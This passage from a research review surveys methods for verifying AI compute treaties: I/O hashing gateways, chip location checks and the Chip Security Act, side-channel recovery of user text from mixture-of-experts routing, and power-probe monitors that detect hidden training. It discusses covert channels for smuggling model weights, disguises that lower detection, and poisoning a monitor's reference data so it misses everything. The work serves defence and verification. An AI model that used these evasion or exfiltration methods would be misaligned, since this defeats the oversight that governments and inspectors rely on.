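*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of network tapping. A gateway on every data line between a data center and the outside world would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that cannot be turned back into the original data, and send only the hashes to inspectors. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

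They would need to check only a small part of it. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% of records false, the chance of finding one in 3,200 checks would be about 96%, however much traffic there was.

The gateway would also rewrite parts of the data packets and even out their timing, because either could carry hidden messages. Passive optical splitters, which divert some of the light in a fibre, would let each side watch the other's equipment. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, which avoids one of the worst problems with on-chip verification.

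The biggest remaining gap is in the models' answers. Inspectors who rerun a model have to tolerate small differences in its output, and a cheat could use those differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which gives 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the output exactly reproducible could close most of this gap. Even then, the gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the data center but would not prevent the computing itself. The team has not yet tested the design on real hardware but expects a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

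Hidden clusters may be a more serious weakness in the framework. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including the RAND study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as dangerous models require less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips as large-scale, so a cluster could be big enough to break their rules but too small for satellites to find reliably. They treat satellite images as a supplement and prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, but that is harder for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies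 that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it limited that search to large facilities.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to deployment. Governments can already use export controls, physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records. But metering on the chip, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches still need research, and these are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms worldwide.

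Ansari's ratings come from published research, including Kulp's 2024 paper, so they are not an independent test, but they are consistent with the RAND study's conclusion that the hardware is not ready. Ansari also argues that treaty hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, because even a powerful government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. The RAND study sets a similar minimum for its on-chip layer, with random inspections to look for the evidence. A back door added during manufacturing would be a bigger problem, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

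### Location checks in late 2026

Location verification is closer to use. Ansari rates software-based checks as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of legislation, Dorsey (2026) says developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. Smuggling is the main reason for interest in location verification. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

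The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This mechanism need not be a function of the chip. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include on-site audits and certification by American companies that keep control of their chips, as well as checks through landmark servers, so the Commerce Department could carry out the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

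*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give owners time to move incriminating items before auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the RAND study also relies on random inspections.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

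In December 2025, Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the product could prevent smuggling. To do that, it would have to work even when a chip's owner was trying to deceive it.

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was close to adding it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to add it and two other chip bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of those, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Kulp's 2024 paper had explored security mechanisms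 as a way to relax export controls, whereas Congress was preparing to add the mechanisms while tightening the controls.

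## Laboratory measurements: what a GPU reveals about its work

Kulp's policy papers were based on the assumption that sensors outside a chip could reveal something about its work. His two laboratory papers from 2026 help show how much these sensors can reveal. A spy might use a GPU's side channels, such as its power draw and radio emissions, to recover a user's private text. An inspector might use them to discover that a GPU is training a new model when its owner has declared that it is answering questions.

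An inspector has an easier job than a spy, because classifying a recording as training, inference or something else involves only three options, while recovering text requires choosing each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. Shielding that protects users' text from spies may also hide the signal from inspectors.

### Recovering text from expert choices

In February 2026, Nuriyev and Kulp published a study of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, language models that send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. This saves computation because most of the model is unused for any given token. But the choice of experts depends on the token and the text before it, so a record of the choices contains information about the text.

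They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It has 24 layers with 32 experts in each, and every layer picks four experts per token. The experiment had three steps:

1. They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token passages, and recorded which experts it chose.
2. They trained other neural networks, called decoders, to work backwards from the expert choices to the tokens.
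3. They tested the decoders on 10 million tokens of text that had not been part of the training data.

The simpler decoder processed the expert choices for one token at a time. The better one was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it processed the choices for all 32 tokens together.

| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in top five | Correct token in top ten |
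|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Whole passage | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

On average, the better decoder got about 29 of the 32 tokens right and the simpler one about 20. Context helps with decoding much as the rest of a sentence helps a person work out a smudged word.

### How much information the choices carry

A rough calculation shows why this is possible. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one of them takes at most log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits of information. The number of ways to pick four experts out of 32 is

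(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

One layer's choice can therefore carry at most log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry at most about 363 bits per token.

The model would reach that limit only if every layer used all 35,960 combinations equally often and independently of the other layers. It doesn't, so Nuriyev and Kulp also measured the entropy of each layer's choices, which is how unpredictable they are:

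H = −Σ p(S) × log₂ p(S)

Here p(S) is the share of tokens for which the layer picks the group of experts S. A layer that always picked the same four experts would have an entropy of zero. The measured entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits. The average is about 8.6 bits per layer, the same as for a choice among roughly 380 equally likely groups.

Even 206 bits is an upper limit, because the layers partly repeat one another, especially the first seven. Some of the information also concerns the earlier text rather than the current token. The calculation shows only that the signal has more than enough capacity to carry 17.6 bits about the token. The decoder's accuracy is better evidence that it does carry them.

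### Defences, and the untested half of the attack

An attacker might not need a side channel. If a company runs a model across other people's computers, a dishonest host can read the expert choices directly. If each expert has its own GPU, seeing which GPU is busy may be enough to reveal them.

Nuriyev and Kulp's main advice is to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself. A company that deletes users' prompts but keeps these records for debugging may still be storing much of what its users wrote. Against side channels, they suggest these measures:

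- balancing the work so that different experts look alike from outside
- adding dummy calculations
- adding some randomness to the choice of experts, or periodically renumbering them
- isolating customers who share hardware, or blocking their access to detailed performance counters, the GPU's built-in tallies of its own activity
- shielding the hardware and removing or securing nearby sensors

Some of these would slow the model or make its answers worse, and the study does not measure by how much. Nuriyev and Kulp did test noisy data by replacing some of the recorded choices with random experts. The decoder became less accurate but still recovered some of the text.

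The biggest limitation is that the experiment took the expert choices as known. A real spy would first have to infer them from power draw or radio signals. Kulp's project description at MATS proposed going from physical signals to expert choices to tokens, but the paper tests only the step from expert choices to tokens. An earlier attack by Ruyi Ding and colleagues inferred expert choices from performance counters, which makes a physical version more plausible, although those counters are a more direct source than a power cable.

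The test conditions also favoured the decoder. It had the choices from all 24 layers, and its training data came from the same model it was attacking. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test whether it would work on a different model. A passage of 32 tokens is only a sentence or two, whereas real prompts can run to thousands. Nuriyev and Kulp expect longer text to be harder to recover.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

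In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested the inspector's side of the problem by measuring the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, a data center GPU. They used Side Channel Cloud, a platform of sensor-equipped GPUs provided by the company Amodo Design for AI security research. According to MATS, Kulp's research fellows use the same platform and can have new equipment added. MATS also credits earlier fellows with a paper on logging for verification without leaking data.

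The sensor was a Rogowski probe, a coil that wraps around the GPU's power cables and picks up the current's magnetic field without an electrical connection to the GPU. It registers changes in the current but not its steady level. An oscilloscope recorded the probe's output about 10 million times a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training. They made ten recordings of each combination of model and task, or 680 in all. They made another 250 of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle, for a total of 930 five-second recordings.

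A program then reduced each recording to 30 measurements, mostly of how the signal was spread across high and low frequencies. None depended on the signal's overall strength, so the classifier could not simply label the busiest GPU as training. The classifier was a pair of random forests, each a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The first forest decided whether the work was AI, and the second separated training from inference.

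The classifier was right 97% of the time on language models it was not trained on. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

Training is recognisable because it has phases that inference lacks. In each training step, the model processes some text (the forward pass). The computer then calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimizer update stands out most, and the signal becomes quieter during it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the update to spend much of its time waiting for memory, which would explain the quieter signal.

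These changes are slow by electronic standards. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, around the upper limit of human hearing. Accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, so inspectors could probably use much simpler equipment than a laboratory oscilloscope.

With 97% accuracy, continuous monitoring would produce about 500 wrong labels per GPU per day, because each day has 17,280 five-second periods. A practical monitor would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm.

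All the recordings also came from one H200. Another GPU might produce different patterns, especially if it had a different design. The inference recordings covered only prefill, when a model processes the prompt. Decode, when the model generates its reply, puts a different load on the GPU because it depends more on memory speed.

### Why not use the GPU's own sensors?

Nvidia GPUs already report their power draw, temperature and clock speed through software called NVML. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari showed earlier in 2026 that checking these readings once a second can reliably detect training when the operator is honest. Using the readings costs almost nothing and doesn't expose the model or its data.

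The weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the sensors. A dishonest operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while the GPU did something else. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it inside the data center and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably also have to monitor it on site continuously. The probe measures only one kind of signal, whereas NVML reports several. Inspectors could use both, so that an operator would have to fake chip reports that matched the probe's readings.

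Deliberate disguise can still lower detection. In the hardest case, a classifier not trained on that disguise detected training 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the rule's settings to cause no extra false alarms in their original 930 recordings, so those recordings alone can't show how often it would cause them elsewhere. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models for which the paper gives figures.

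### Checking work against a declaration

A follow-up in November 2026 took a different approach. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an H200 from Amodo Design and the same model of probe. Kulp is not an author. His classifier with Gargiulo has to recognise training, whereas Kimpson's monitor only has to recognise whatever the operator has declared and treat everything else as suspicious. It works as follows:

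1. The inspector records the GPU doing each kind of declared work, in this case reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns what those recordings look like. It splits the data at random, over and over, and gives a high score to anything that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.
3. The inspector scores a second set of declared recordings and sets a threshold that only 5% of them exceed.
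4. The monitor then scores the latest five seconds of current once a second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive scores are above the threshold.

Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor's scores exceeded the threshold for at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson tried to disguise it. In a day of test recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds.

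It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. It raised none in the roughly 28 minutes spent writing replies, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. An inspector responsible for thousands of GPUs would need a much tighter limit.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. In one test, Kimpson left prompt reading and idle time out of step 2 but included idle time in step 3. The algorithm classified idling as unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who included training in the reference recordings could prevent the monitor from detecting it in a similar way.

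Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rough check, a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of reply-writing from other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run some known training to check that the monitor flags it. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while the working one flagged all of it. This test can still miss a partial failure, because ordinary training is easier to spot than hidden training.

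An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI calculations kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. The monitor might suit an operator with a short, stable list of jobs. A cloud company that runs many models for many customers would have to record far more. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

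Kimpson also reanalysed Gargiulo and Kulp's data and got 91% accuracy instead of 97%. The reanalysis used 25 measurements per recording instead of 30, and about 200,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp had reported 95% to 96% at similar sampling rates, so the lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result still supports their main finding, but the accuracy seems to depend on how researchers process the signal.

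Their classifier had mixed results on Kimpson's new recordings. A version trained only on undisguised work missed one of three hidden training runs completely. A version that also learned from disguised training caught all three, but it mistook every recording of prompt reading for training. Neither version mislabelled any reply-writing, even though the original data contained no examples of it.

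### From one GPU to a data center

Fitting a probe to every GPU in a large training run would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to look for training in a data center's power readings instead. When many GPUs train one model in step, their power draw rises and falls together, and the method searches for that rhythm among the declared inference. In simulations of long training runs, it detected most of the runs an operator had tried to hide, and did so within a day. That would be fast enough for a run lasting weeks or months, if the method works as well on a real data center's power supply.
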